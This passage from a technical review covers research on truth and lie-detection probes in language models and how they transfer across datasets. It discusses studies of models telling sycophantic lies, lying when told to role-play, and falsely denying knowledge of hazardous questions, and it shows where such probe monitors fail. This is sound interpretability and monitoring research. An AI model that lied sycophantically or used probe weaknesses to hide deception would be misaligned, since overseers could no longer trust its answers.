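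Poulis and colleagues also made statements harder to check while keeping their subject fixed. Their simplest statements say that one city is in one country. Harder ones involve counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They also used sums with one, two or three operations, where the false answers were off by 10 or less.

Probes for single facts worked in early layers, while probes for counting and arithmetic needed later ones. Even at layer 25, probes trained on simpler statements transferred poorly to harder ones. A probe trained on statements that count two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about truth that the probe trained on lists of two did not use. Simpler training data does not explain the gap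 between 0.82 and the near-perfect score for lists of two, because that gap remains after training on lists of five.

When a probe was trained and tested on the same task, its score dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and longer lists made it only slightly worse. With two cities, "exactly 2" only requires both to be in the named country, so the model doesn't have to count. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the need to keep track of intermediate results limits the score. They acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, so length could contribute. The size of the training set could also matter. Each counting task had 1,400 training statements and each arithmetic task had 700, with 4,096 numbers per activation. If the truth signal is weaker in harder tasks, training sets of this size could be large enough for easier tasks but too small for harder ones.

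Changing the text around a statement also changed the direction the probe learned. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained with this addition had directions nearly perpendicular to those of probes trained without it. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because probes trained with differently worded questions had very similar directions.

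The question improved transfer in some cases. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without a question and 1.0 with one. Probes trained on sums with two operations did poorly on simple facts without a question but reached 0.96 with one. In a control, Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence". These additions changed the directions less and did not have the same effect on transfer. Asking for an assessment of the statement therefore seems to matter, as it did when Zhang and colleagues added a question to the True-False statements. But even with the question, the directions were close to those for plain statements when "Answer:" was missing from the end.

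Transfer to harder counting tasks remained a problem with every instruction. The effects differed between model families. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting statements to classify simple facts.

### Training again on the altered text

When a probe trained on ordinary statements fails on altered ones, the next step is to train a new probe on altered statements and test it on others of the same kind. If the new probe works, the activations contain information about whether the altered statements are true, and the first probe failed because of its training data. If the new probe fails too, the language model may not represent the truth of the altered statements in a form the probe can use.

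Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested more than 2,000 probes on ten language models, using the True-False statements and question–answer pairs from three benchmarks. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the text into French and Spanish, or negated it. All of these changes except negation were meant to preserve the meaning. For each version, they trained a linear probe and a neural network. They also used a method without a trained probe, in which they gave the language model six examples, asked it whether a statement was true, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

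On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Typing errors, punctuation and unusual word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, although perplexity hardly changed. Negation had no measurable effect on the neural network's AUROC. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures on negation in earlier work came from the trained probes, while the other changes weaken the language model's own representation of truth.

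Different experiments on negation give consistent results. Training on negated statements works, and so does training on a balanced mixture. The claim about the other changes is less certain, because retraining can fail for other reasons.

One of them is sampling error. If typing errors make the activations noisier, a probe needs more statements to reach the same accuracy, even if the truth signal is as strong as before. The results from direct questioning partly answer this objection, because it involves no probe training and its AUROC fell even more steeply with perplexity than that of either probe. Among the Llama models, though, the neural-network probe's scores fell much more steeply for the 70-billion-parameter model than for smaller ones, while direct questioning became slightly more robust with size. A larger model has longer activation vectors, so the probe has more weights to fit.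 Its poor results on the largest model may therefore be due more to the probe than to the model's knowledge.

Altering a statement can also change its meaning. A single typo in "Indium has the symbol In" can make the symbol wrong while the statement is still labelled "true". Machine translation can cause similar errors. Bürger and colleagues got good results with probes trained only on English when they tested them on German statements whose translations a native speaker had checked. Haller and colleagues found a clear drop in performance on machine-translated French and Spanish, even with retrained probes. Translation quality plausibly explains part of the difference, though the languages, language models or statements could also contribute.

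Plotting the retrained probe's score against the number of altered training statements would help to separate these explanations. If the score is still rising at the largest number available, researchers can't yet attribute a low score to the language model. If it has levelled off, and people who read the altered text agree with the labels, a weaker representation becomes more likely. Researchers can also train a joint probe on both original and altered statements. If separate probes work well but the joint one doesn't, the information is present in both forms but does not lie along a single direction that a linear probe can use.

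### Statements that are neither true nor false

The standard training sets contain only claims with a definite truth value, so they can't be used to test how a probe will treat a claim about a city that does not exist. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of claims without one. Invented statements contain made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements are about things from known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob.

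They recorded activations from sixteen language models and trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, including the invented and fictional ones. Then they changed the labels of one group to "true", retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its predictions changed. The table also shows the relabelled group's share of the enlarged "true" class, calculated from the sizes of the full datasets.

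| Subject | Relabelled group | Share of the "true" class | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | Invented | 39% | 4.8% |
| City locations | Fictional | 20% | 1.1% |
| Medical treatments | Invented | 25% | 12.2% |
| Medical treatments | Fictional | 21% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | Invented | 59% | 40.6% |
| Word definitions | Fictional | 50% | 9.0% |

I calculated the last figure from the paper's counts, 887 of 9,888 predictions, although its text gives 8.2 per cent. The size of the relabelled group doesn't explain the main pattern. Fictional statements made up half of the "true" class for word definitions but changed far fewer predictions than invented statements did. Invented statements also had a larger effect on medical treatments than on cities, although their share was smaller for medical treatments.

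Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The activations of invented statements were close to those of ordinary true and false statements, while fictional statements formed a separate cluster. A probe can classify a separate cluster as true with little effect on the other statements. This is harder for statements that lie among the ordinary ones, and for word definitions the probe's new direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one.

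They argue that, because the activations stayed fixed, the changes reveal weaknesses in the language models' representation of truth. That doesn't follow, because the relabelling changed what the probe had to learn. The relabelled groups contain both affirmative and negated statements, all marked as true. A probe that tracks only truth can't fit labels that mark both "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and "Norminsk is not in Jamoates" as true. To fit them, the probe has to use some other feature, such as whether the names are familiar. If that feature were hard to separate from truth, many predictions could change even if the language model had an excellent representation of truth.

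The signal for word definitions seems weak even before any relabelling. The counts seem to cover only statements that are really true, and the original probe labelled 94 per cent of them true for cities, 77 per cent for medical treatments and 70 per cent for definitions. The three topics rank in the same order for stability after relabelling invented statements. The weak signal could come from the language models or from the labels, since many words have several meanings and a definition marked false may fit one of them. Having people check the definitions that the original probe got wrong would help to distinguish these causes.

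## Experiments that move a probe to another dataset or task

Researchers with several datasets can train a probe on each one and test it on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. The diagonal entries, where $i = j$, come from new statements in the probe's own dataset. The loss from training on dataset $i$ instead of dataset $j$ is

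$$L_{ij} = A_{jj} - A_{ij}.$$

This comparison keeps the test data fixed. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities scores 0.99 on cities and 0.75 on exam questions. If a probe trained on exam questions scores 0.77 on exam questions, training on cities instead lowers the score by only 0.02. The other 0.22 of the drop from 0.99 to 0.75 occurs because exam questions are harder.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found large losses when they moved linear probes between six datasets of honest and dishonest text. The probes used the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Scores averaged 0.983 when a probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.732 across the 30 pairings of different datasets. Six of those 30 scores were below 0.5, meaning that the probe tended to rank honest answers as more likely to be lies than dishonest ones. Other studies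 have found much smaller losses, and researchers disagree about whether language models have a truth direction that works across tasks.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

The evidence against broad transfer comes mainly from probes that predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer seven sets of questions, and used a second language model to label each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. They then trained a logistic-regression probe for each set, using the last layer's activation at the token that ends the answer.

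Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, worked on one another's questions. Transfer was poor for BioASQ, which has biology questions, and for SVAMP and GSM8K, which have arithmetic word problems. The results were similar at layer 21, at the token before the end of the answer, and in two other language models. Probes trained on six of the datasets still scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also tried a more flexible detector, in which a gate chose among 16 small neural networks, but it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

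They tested the practical effect by using such probes to accept or reject answers to a new set of questions. With the ordinary cut-off, the probes accepted an average of 52 per cent of correct answers and 34 per cent of incorrect ones. This would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63 if both groups' scores were Gaussian with equal spread, though the figure is rough because the percentages are averaged over tasks. A more cautious way of setting the cut-off reduced acceptance of incorrect answers to 9 per cent, but also reduced acceptance of correct ones to 24 per cent.

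*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with the same language model. It trained and tested detectors on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions (short factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects). One detector used activations from the question alone, and another also used the answer. The transfer test always used layer 19, because choosing a layer for each test set would have used information about that set. Most AUROCs on a new question set were between 0.72 and 0.88 for the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. When the detector that also used the answer was trained and tested on the same set at the best layer, it scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Transfer therefore lowered the AUROC only slightly in some cases, but by more than 0.1 in others.

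The two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions. Both include TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and both found good transfer between sets of general factual questions. The choice of question sets is a more likely reason for the different conclusions than the type of detector or the layer. Bhatnagar and colleagues had no set devoted to arithmetic or biology, though some MMLU-Pro questions involve calculation. Their detector was a small transformer, a type of neural network, but Azizian and colleagues gained nothing from a more complex detector. Transfer also remained poor in Azizian and colleagues' experiment when they used layer 21.

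The question-only detector also shows why correctness probes may be hard to transfer. It predicts whether the language model will succeed before the model has written an answer, so it can't be judging the answer's truth. With Qwen, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.87 when trained and tested on the same set. A probe that uses the finished answer could rely on the same signs of difficulty. A trivia question might be hard because of an obscure name, and an arithmetic problem because of the number of steps, so signs learned from one need not help with the other. This fits the low accuracy that Servedio and colleagues found on questions that the model answered correctly only about half the time.

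### From short statements to questions and conversations

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained three kinds of linear probe and a small neural network on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were supplied affirmative and negated statements about six topics, rather than the model's answers. All four probes did better than chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder for three of the topics.

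They then tested the probes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with its correct answer and one incorrect answer. This design controls for difficulty, since a probe that responded only to the question would give both answers the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. The probes trained on statements did better than chance and generally improved when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Making three of the five example answers wrong hardly changed the scores, so the probes seemed to respond to the last answer and not to the general accuracy of the prompt.

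Probes trained on MMLU generally had lower AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on short statements, so the loss in the transfer matrix was negative. One possible reason is sampling error, because the MMLU probes had only about 4,000 training examples (70 per cent of 5,700 question–answer pairs) for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Llama probably could not answer many of the questions correctly, which would also make the truth signal weaker than in simple statements.

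The split may also have lowered the diagonal score. The two answers to a question have opposite labels, and if the researchers assigned rows individually at random, about 70 per cent of test rows had the other answer to the same question in the training set. Splitting by question would show whether short statements are better training data for MMLU or the diagonal score was too low.

The researchers also used a probe to filter Llama's own answers to TriviaQA questions. Without filtering, 55.3 per cent of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of all the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct. It transferred well enough to improve accuracy, but it can be calculated from these figures that it rejected only about 35 per cent of the incorrect answers, while keeping about 93 per cent of the correct ones.

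A probe can fail to transfer when a false statement changes position, even if the statement stays the same. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put 5,202 true and false statements into three kinds of short conversation, and made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the statement. They trained linear probes on one format and tested them on another, always leaving the test topic out of training. The probes used the last token's activation in two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama-3 and Ministral.

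Probes trained on plain statements or short conversations worked well on conversations that ended with the true or false statement, but very poorly when more text followed it. The same was true when the probes used only the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most, so having fewer training examples than dimensions was not the main cause of the poor results.

They largely fixed the problem by ending every conversation, in both training and testing, with a phrase that asked the model to judge whether the conversation contained lies. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the improvement came from giving every conversation the same ending. The phrase slightly lowered accuracy on some short formats.

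Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each topic and format, including those in the test data, so their result is about the probe's direction, not its cut-off. Someone with a single new conversation couldn't do this subtraction. It would be worth testing the probe at the end of each sentence in the conversation instead, where the last token is closer to the claim.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

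*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports both successful and failed transfer within one language model. The researchers used statements that were true by definition, facts about the world, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds and judgements about whether an action is wrong. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Some false statements contained "not", while others changed a number or replaced a name.

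The probes used activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over all tokens in the model's reply. A probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. The scores may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer and other settings based on how well probes transferred among these same types.

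Transfer to sycophantic lies was much worse, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked Llama a science question from MMLU, then asked it again with an introduction from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If Llama switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user preferred Llama's original answer and Llama kept it.

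Calling the switch a lie assumes that Llama still believed its first answer. It could have accepted the expert's opinion, in which case its activations might contain no sign of a lie. Llama switched less often when it was confident, which fits both this explanation and the researchers'. They got similar results after keeping only questions that Llama first answered with a probability above 0.5, or only those it first answered correctly, but neither filter rules out a real change of mind.

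The language model's training also affected transfer. Probes trained on the four types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version. The researchers suggest that the training that turns a base model into a chat model makes its representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods.

In a second kind of lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers count a true statement as a lie and a false one as honest. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this set. The reversed labels therefore partly explain why probes trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this set, so they were not simply detecting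 literal truth, which would have given a score far below 0.5.

The probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each type as the best single-type probe. It must respond to something closer to honesty in context, or combine several features that work for different types of data. A probe that responded only to literal truth would rank the statements with reversed labels the wrong way round.

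### Comparing the directions of two probes

To explain poor transfer, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had one above 0.7. Across pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. They describe most of the directions as nearly orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would suggest that the probes had a good deal in common.

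They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, and compared which of the 3,584 numbers each probe used. The overlap was above 30 per cent for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 15 per cent for most pairs. Low overlap is weak evidence of separate signals, because such a penalty often keeps one of several correlated numbers and drops the rest, and which one it keeps can depend on the sample. Two sparse probes trained on different halves of TriviaQA would provide a useful baseline, since they would differ only for reasons other than a change of task.

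Another problem with the ordinary cosine is that it treats all dimensions equally. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of thousands of others. Two probes each have a weight of 1 in the first direction and unrelated weights with a total length of 3 in the others. Their cosine is only about $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, although they give almost identical scores to every statement.

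*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* avoids this with a covariance-weighted cosine, also called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ is the direction of the probe trained on another dataset, $w_B$ is the direction of the probe trained on the test dataset, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which is more than 0.99 in the example above.

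Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The researchers leave a theoretical explanation of this close fit to future work, but a simple model accounts for much of it. If probe $B$ separates the test classes almost perfectly, with little variation within each class, its scores are nearly the same as the labels. The weighted cosine is then close to $\rho$, the correlation between probe $A$'s scores and the labels. With equally large classes and Gaussian scores with equal spread,

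$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

This gives AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95 for correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so AUROC rises almost linearly with correlation. The weighted cosine is therefore close to being another measure of transfer. It is less useful for predicting transfer, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test dataset, and a researcher with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. Its main use is to show that a small ordinary cosine doesn't imply poor transfer.

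Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point about how close the measure is to the detector's own performance. In their data, it still explained more of the variation in transfer than the ordinary cosine did (67 per cent against 41 per cent), but the fit was much looser than in the earlier result. They compared directions built from role-play instead of ordinary truth probes, so this is not a strict replication.

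### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Work | Text | What the label marks | Language model and layer | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Correct answer | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 28 | Good between general factual sets, mostly poor elsewhere |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | The model's own answers | Correct answer | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 19 | Mostly 0.75 to 0.93 with the answer |
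| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Supplied statements, then questions with answers | True statement or correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | Better than chance on logical combinations and question answering |
| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Supplied statements and conversations | True statement | Two 8B models, several layers | Good only if the statement comes last |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Supplied statements, plus the model's own answers for sycophancy | True or honest statement | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Good among five types, about 0.55 on two kinds of lying |
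| Al Zami and colleagues | Mostly the model's own answers | Honest answer | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 40 | 0.732 on average |

Differences in what the label measures are probably one of the main reasons a probe fails on another dataset or task. When researchers supply the statements, their truth does not depend on the language model, and each true statement can be paired with a false counterpart. When the model writes the answers, the label also depends on which facts it has learned and how hard the question is. When the label marks lying, it depends on what the model believes and what the situation requires. A probe could detect one of these properties very well and still fail on another.

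Using a larger language model does not solve the problem. Probes on weaker models transferred less well to negated statements, but the losses that Al Zami and colleagues found and the failure on sycophancy both occurred in a model with 70 billion parameters.

The score for a single pair of training and test datasets can change completely with the layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest statements and tested it on a dataset in which Llama denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Choosing layer 40 after seeing these scores would make a transfer that failed at layer 20 look like a success.

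In the same dataset, similar wording can also make transfer look better than it is. Nearly all the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers do not, so a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. On replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer", the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779. A high transfer score between two datasets therefore needs the same checks for confounds as a high score within one dataset.

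### What failed transfer can show

A probe can transfer poorly even when the language model has a direction that works on the test set, because the training set may not lead the probe to that direction. In the earlier two-feature example, every activation contained the truth feature at full strength, yet the probe's AUROC fell to 0.03 when the confound reversed.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* presents evidence that real activations contain both general and narrow directions. The researchers trained a probe on all types of data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical claims to 100 per cent on a dataset about insider trading. After they had removed the general directions and those shared by some of the types, new probes trained on one type were still accurate on that type but close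 to chance on the others. When a training set contains only one type of truth, nothing in it favours the general direction over the narrow ones.

A small calculation shows what such a mixture does to comparisons between probes. Suppose seven tasks each give a probe with the direction

$$\theta_i = g + s_i,$$

where $g$ is a shared direction of length 1 and each $s_i$ is a task-specific part of length 2, at right angles to $g$ and to all the others. Any two probes have a cosine of only 0.2, although all seven contain $g$. The average of six probes has a cosine of 0.77 with $g$, because the specific parts shrink when averaged. But no combination of those six has a cosine above 0.35 with the seventh probe, since none contains that task's specific part.

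Azizian and colleagues also tested whether a weighted combination of six tasks' probes could match a probe trained on the seventh, choosing the weights with labelled data from the seventh task. The combination did worse, which shows that the other tasks lack something useful for the seventh. They drew a stronger conclusion, taking the result as direct evidence that the tasks have separate directions. In the calculation, however, the combination would also do worse if the tasks shared a direction, provided that the task-specific part also helps on the seventh task.

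The failures on longer conversations are a clearer case because adding a phrase at the end restored much of the transfer without changing the statements or their labels. The language model had the information it needed to judge the statements, but the last token's activation did not contain it in the form the probe had learned.

A joint probe can succeed without a shared signal. If each of six domains had its own truth direction, and the other five directions added little noise in that domain, the sum of all six would classify statements in every domain. Azizian and colleagues found something like this when they added the weights of probes trained on separate tasks. The sum did about as well as a probe trained on all the tasks together, and both were only slightly worse than separate probes. Their data are therefore also consistent with one direction that works fairly well on all seven tasks,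 as in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, although the two papers draw opposite conclusions.

Changing the model's activations gives some further support to the idea that a general direction may be a combination of narrow ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving activations along most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones on 1,024 factual questions, while moving them along the general direction slightly reduced it. The researchers suggest that a general direction may combine narrow directions that the model uses, without the model using the combination itself. The general direction would then be suitable for detecting falsehoods but not for correcting them. However, the test questions were all factual, which gave directions trained on factual statements an advantage over one that also had to cover sycophancy.

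Leaving a domain out of joint training is a better test of whether domains share a signal, because the probe can't learn the omitted domain's own direction. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, the average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. The datasets therefore share something useful, whether it is honesty or a common confound. However, Azizian and colleagues still found large drops in performance when they left out a task.

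A joint probe would provide evidence against a shared direction only if it failed despite plenty of training examples from every domain, while separate probes succeeded. Even then, the result would rule out only a shared linear direction at the chosen layer and token.

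## Experiments that vary the amount and variety of training data

Adding more examples of the same kind to a training set reduces sampling error, but removing a confound requires different kinds of data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test of how each change affects truth probes, mainly using LLaMA-2-7b-chat.

### From one dataset to forty-one

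A logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82 per cent accurate on held-out TruthfulQA answers but only 54 per cent accurate on eight other datasets. The accuracy of a mean-difference probe fell from 77 to 51 per cent. Asking the language model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent accuracy both on TruthfulQA and on the other datasets, where it did better than either probe.

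Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets and grouped similar ones into 17 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They trained on the 41 datasets in 14 of these tasks and tested on the eight datasets in the other three tasks (short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion). Each dataset had up to 800 training rows and 100 validation rows. Most of the incorrect answers were wrong multiple-choice options or convincing falsehoods written by GPT-4.

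The probes used the outputs of attention heads rather than a layer's full activation. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-2-7b has 1,024 of them, each with an output of 128 numbers. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on every head, chose the one or two heads whose probes were most accurate on each dataset's validation rows, and joined the outputs of all the chosen heads into one vector for the final probe.

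The table shows average accuracy on the three unseen tasks.

| Language model | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13b-chat | 72.6% | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 72.2% | 77.1% | 59.1% |

Probes trained on many datasets were clearly better than probes trained on TruthfulQA alone, but their advantage over asking the model was much less consistent. That advantage almost disappeared for the 13-billion-parameter model. Mistral-7b had no chat training, so asking it was a weak comparison, which partly explains the size of the probes' advantage for that model.

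Two of the test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, were also in the training data, in versions where GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into sentences. Liu and colleagues do not state whether the same questions appeared in training and testing. Any overlap did not inflate the overall result, however, since the LLaMA-2-7b averages would be slightly higher without those two datasets, at 69.8 and 72.2 per cent.

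They also fine-tuned the whole language model to classify answers. When trained on one task, the fine-tuned model did worse than the probes on unseen tasks, but when trained on all 14 it reached 77.7 per cent. It is a more flexible classifier than the probes, and it gained more than they did from a greater variety of training tasks.

### Logistic regression or mean difference

Liu and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-2-7b experiment with training data closer to the test data:

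| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Also training rows from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The mean-difference probe hardly changed because no single dataset has much influence on it. If the datasets are equally large and half the statements in each are true, the probe's direction is the average of the directions for the separate datasets. One dataset out of 49 then contributes only about 2 per cent of the average, so any feature specific to it has little effect. Logistic regression can give such a feature much more weight if this reduces errors on that dataset without causing many errors elsewhere. The extra weight helps if the test statements come from the same dataset, but it is useless or harmful on an unseen task.

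Some of the features logistic regression learned may be unrelated to truth. More than half of its gain between the first and last rows of the table came from two summarisation datasets, where its accuracy rose from 64 to 90 per cent and from 81 to 96 per cent. In both, the correct summaries came with the original dataset and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, so a probe trained on examples from these datasets could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

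The mean-difference probe's lead on unseen tasks is less certain. For LLaMA-2-7b, the lead was 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points across the eight test datasets. It was 1.3 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 5.0 for Mistral-7b. Although the mean-difference probe was ahead in all three models, the results are not independent because they come from the same test datasets.

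### Ten rows or eight hundred

When Liu and colleagues trained probes on more tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose. When they kept all 41 datasets but cut the training rows from 800 to 10 per dataset, accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the variety of training data matters more than the amount.

Ten rows from each of 41 datasets still make 410 rows, which is not a tiny training set. The paper describes varying only the training split, so choosing the heads presumably still used another 100 labelled validation rows per dataset, or about 4,100 in total. Someone with only 410 labelled examples would have to use some of them to choose the heads.

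Adding tasks also adds rows, so the rise in accuracy with the number of tasks doesn't isolate the effect of variety. A better comparison is between the TruthfulQA probe and the probes trained on 410 rows from 41 datasets. The TruthfulQA probe had up to 800 training rows and was 54 per cent accurate on the eight other datasets, while the 410-row probes did about as well as the probes that were 70 per cent accurate. This suggests that variety matters more than the number of rows, but the comparison includes only one narrow training set, and TruthfulQA is unusual because its questions invite answers based on misconceptions.

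A simple model, which adds noise to the earlier example of shared and task-specific directions, shows how the two effects combine. Let $G$ be the length of the shared truth direction, $c$ the length of each topic-specific part, and $s$ the size of the noise in each of $d$ directions. If a mean-difference probe is trained on $n$ rows from each of $K$ topics, the cosine between its direction and the shared one is about

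$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{G}{\sqrt{G^2 + \dfrac{c^2}{K} + \dfrac{4ds^2}{Kn}}}.$$

More rows per topic reduce only the last term, which is the sampling error. More topics reduce both the last term and the one for topic-specific features. With $G = 4s$, $c = 8s$ and $d = 100$, the formula gives:

| Topics | Rows per topic | Total rows | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 410 | 0.44 |
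| 1 | 32,800 | 32,800 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 41 | 410 | 0.83 |
| 41 | 10 | 410 | 0.93 |
| 41 | 800 | 32,800 | 0.95 |

These numbers reproduce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found, but only because noise is confined to 100 directions. With equal noise in 5,120 directions, the cosine for 41 topics would be 0.49 with 10 rows per topic and 0.94 with 800, so the number of rows would matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues suggest that 10 rows were enough because the probes are linear, but the noise must also be small or limited to relatively few directions.

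The model also assumes that each topic's specific features are unrelated to those of other topics. If GPT-4 wrote the false answers in many of the datasets, its style would be part of the shared direction, and adding more such datasets would not remove it. One well-chosen addition, such as the opposites of the statements already in the training data, can help more than several random ones.

To separate the effect of variety from that of amount, a researcher could train probes on a fixed total of, say, 410 rows drawn from 1, 5, 10 or 41 topics, and test them all on the same unseen topics. Repeating this with larger totals would show whether the best number of topics depends on the number of rows. Each condition needs several random choices of topics, because a single topic may be unusually good or bad for training. Labelled rows used for validation should count towards the total.

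### Experiments with a fixed total

Outside truth probing, *Activation Oracles* (2025) varied both the amount and the variety of data used to train the language model Qwen3-8B to answer questions about activations. One version had 400,000 training examples from two kinds of data, another had 400,000 from three kinds, and the last had a million from all three. The second version did better than the first, which could be because its data was more varied or because the third kind, which made up 60 per cent of it, was especially useful. The last version did best, so more data also helped.

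*DIVE* (2026) compared adding variety with adding data when training language models to use software tools. One set of models was trained on 12,000 examples drawn from one to four domains, and another on 12,000 to 48,000 examples of a single kind of research task, with the same search and browsing tools throughout. Adding variety improved performance on new tools more consistently than adding data, even when the less varied dataset was four times as large. Extra data of the same kind mainly improved familiar routines. This is good evidence that variety helps, but the experiment trained whole language models, which have far more capacity to learn narrow routines than a linear probe does.

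The experiment closest to truth probing is in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), which trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect three properties of conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four other language models wrote the training conversations, in sets of 10 to 590. The test data had four kinds of conversation for each of the first two properties and six for the third.

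Checkervarty fitted each curve of AUROC against the number of training samples $n$ with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}.$$

Here $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ controls its steepness. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of samples that gives half the total improvement. The median $m$ was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

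The difference was mostly not due to harder individual kinds. When all the training samples were of the same kind as the test data, the median half-gain size was only 7 to 17 for every property. What differed was how useful samples of one kind were for another. Checkervarty measured this by training on samples of the test kind alone, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except the test kind. With real conversations instead of generated ones, the medians were:

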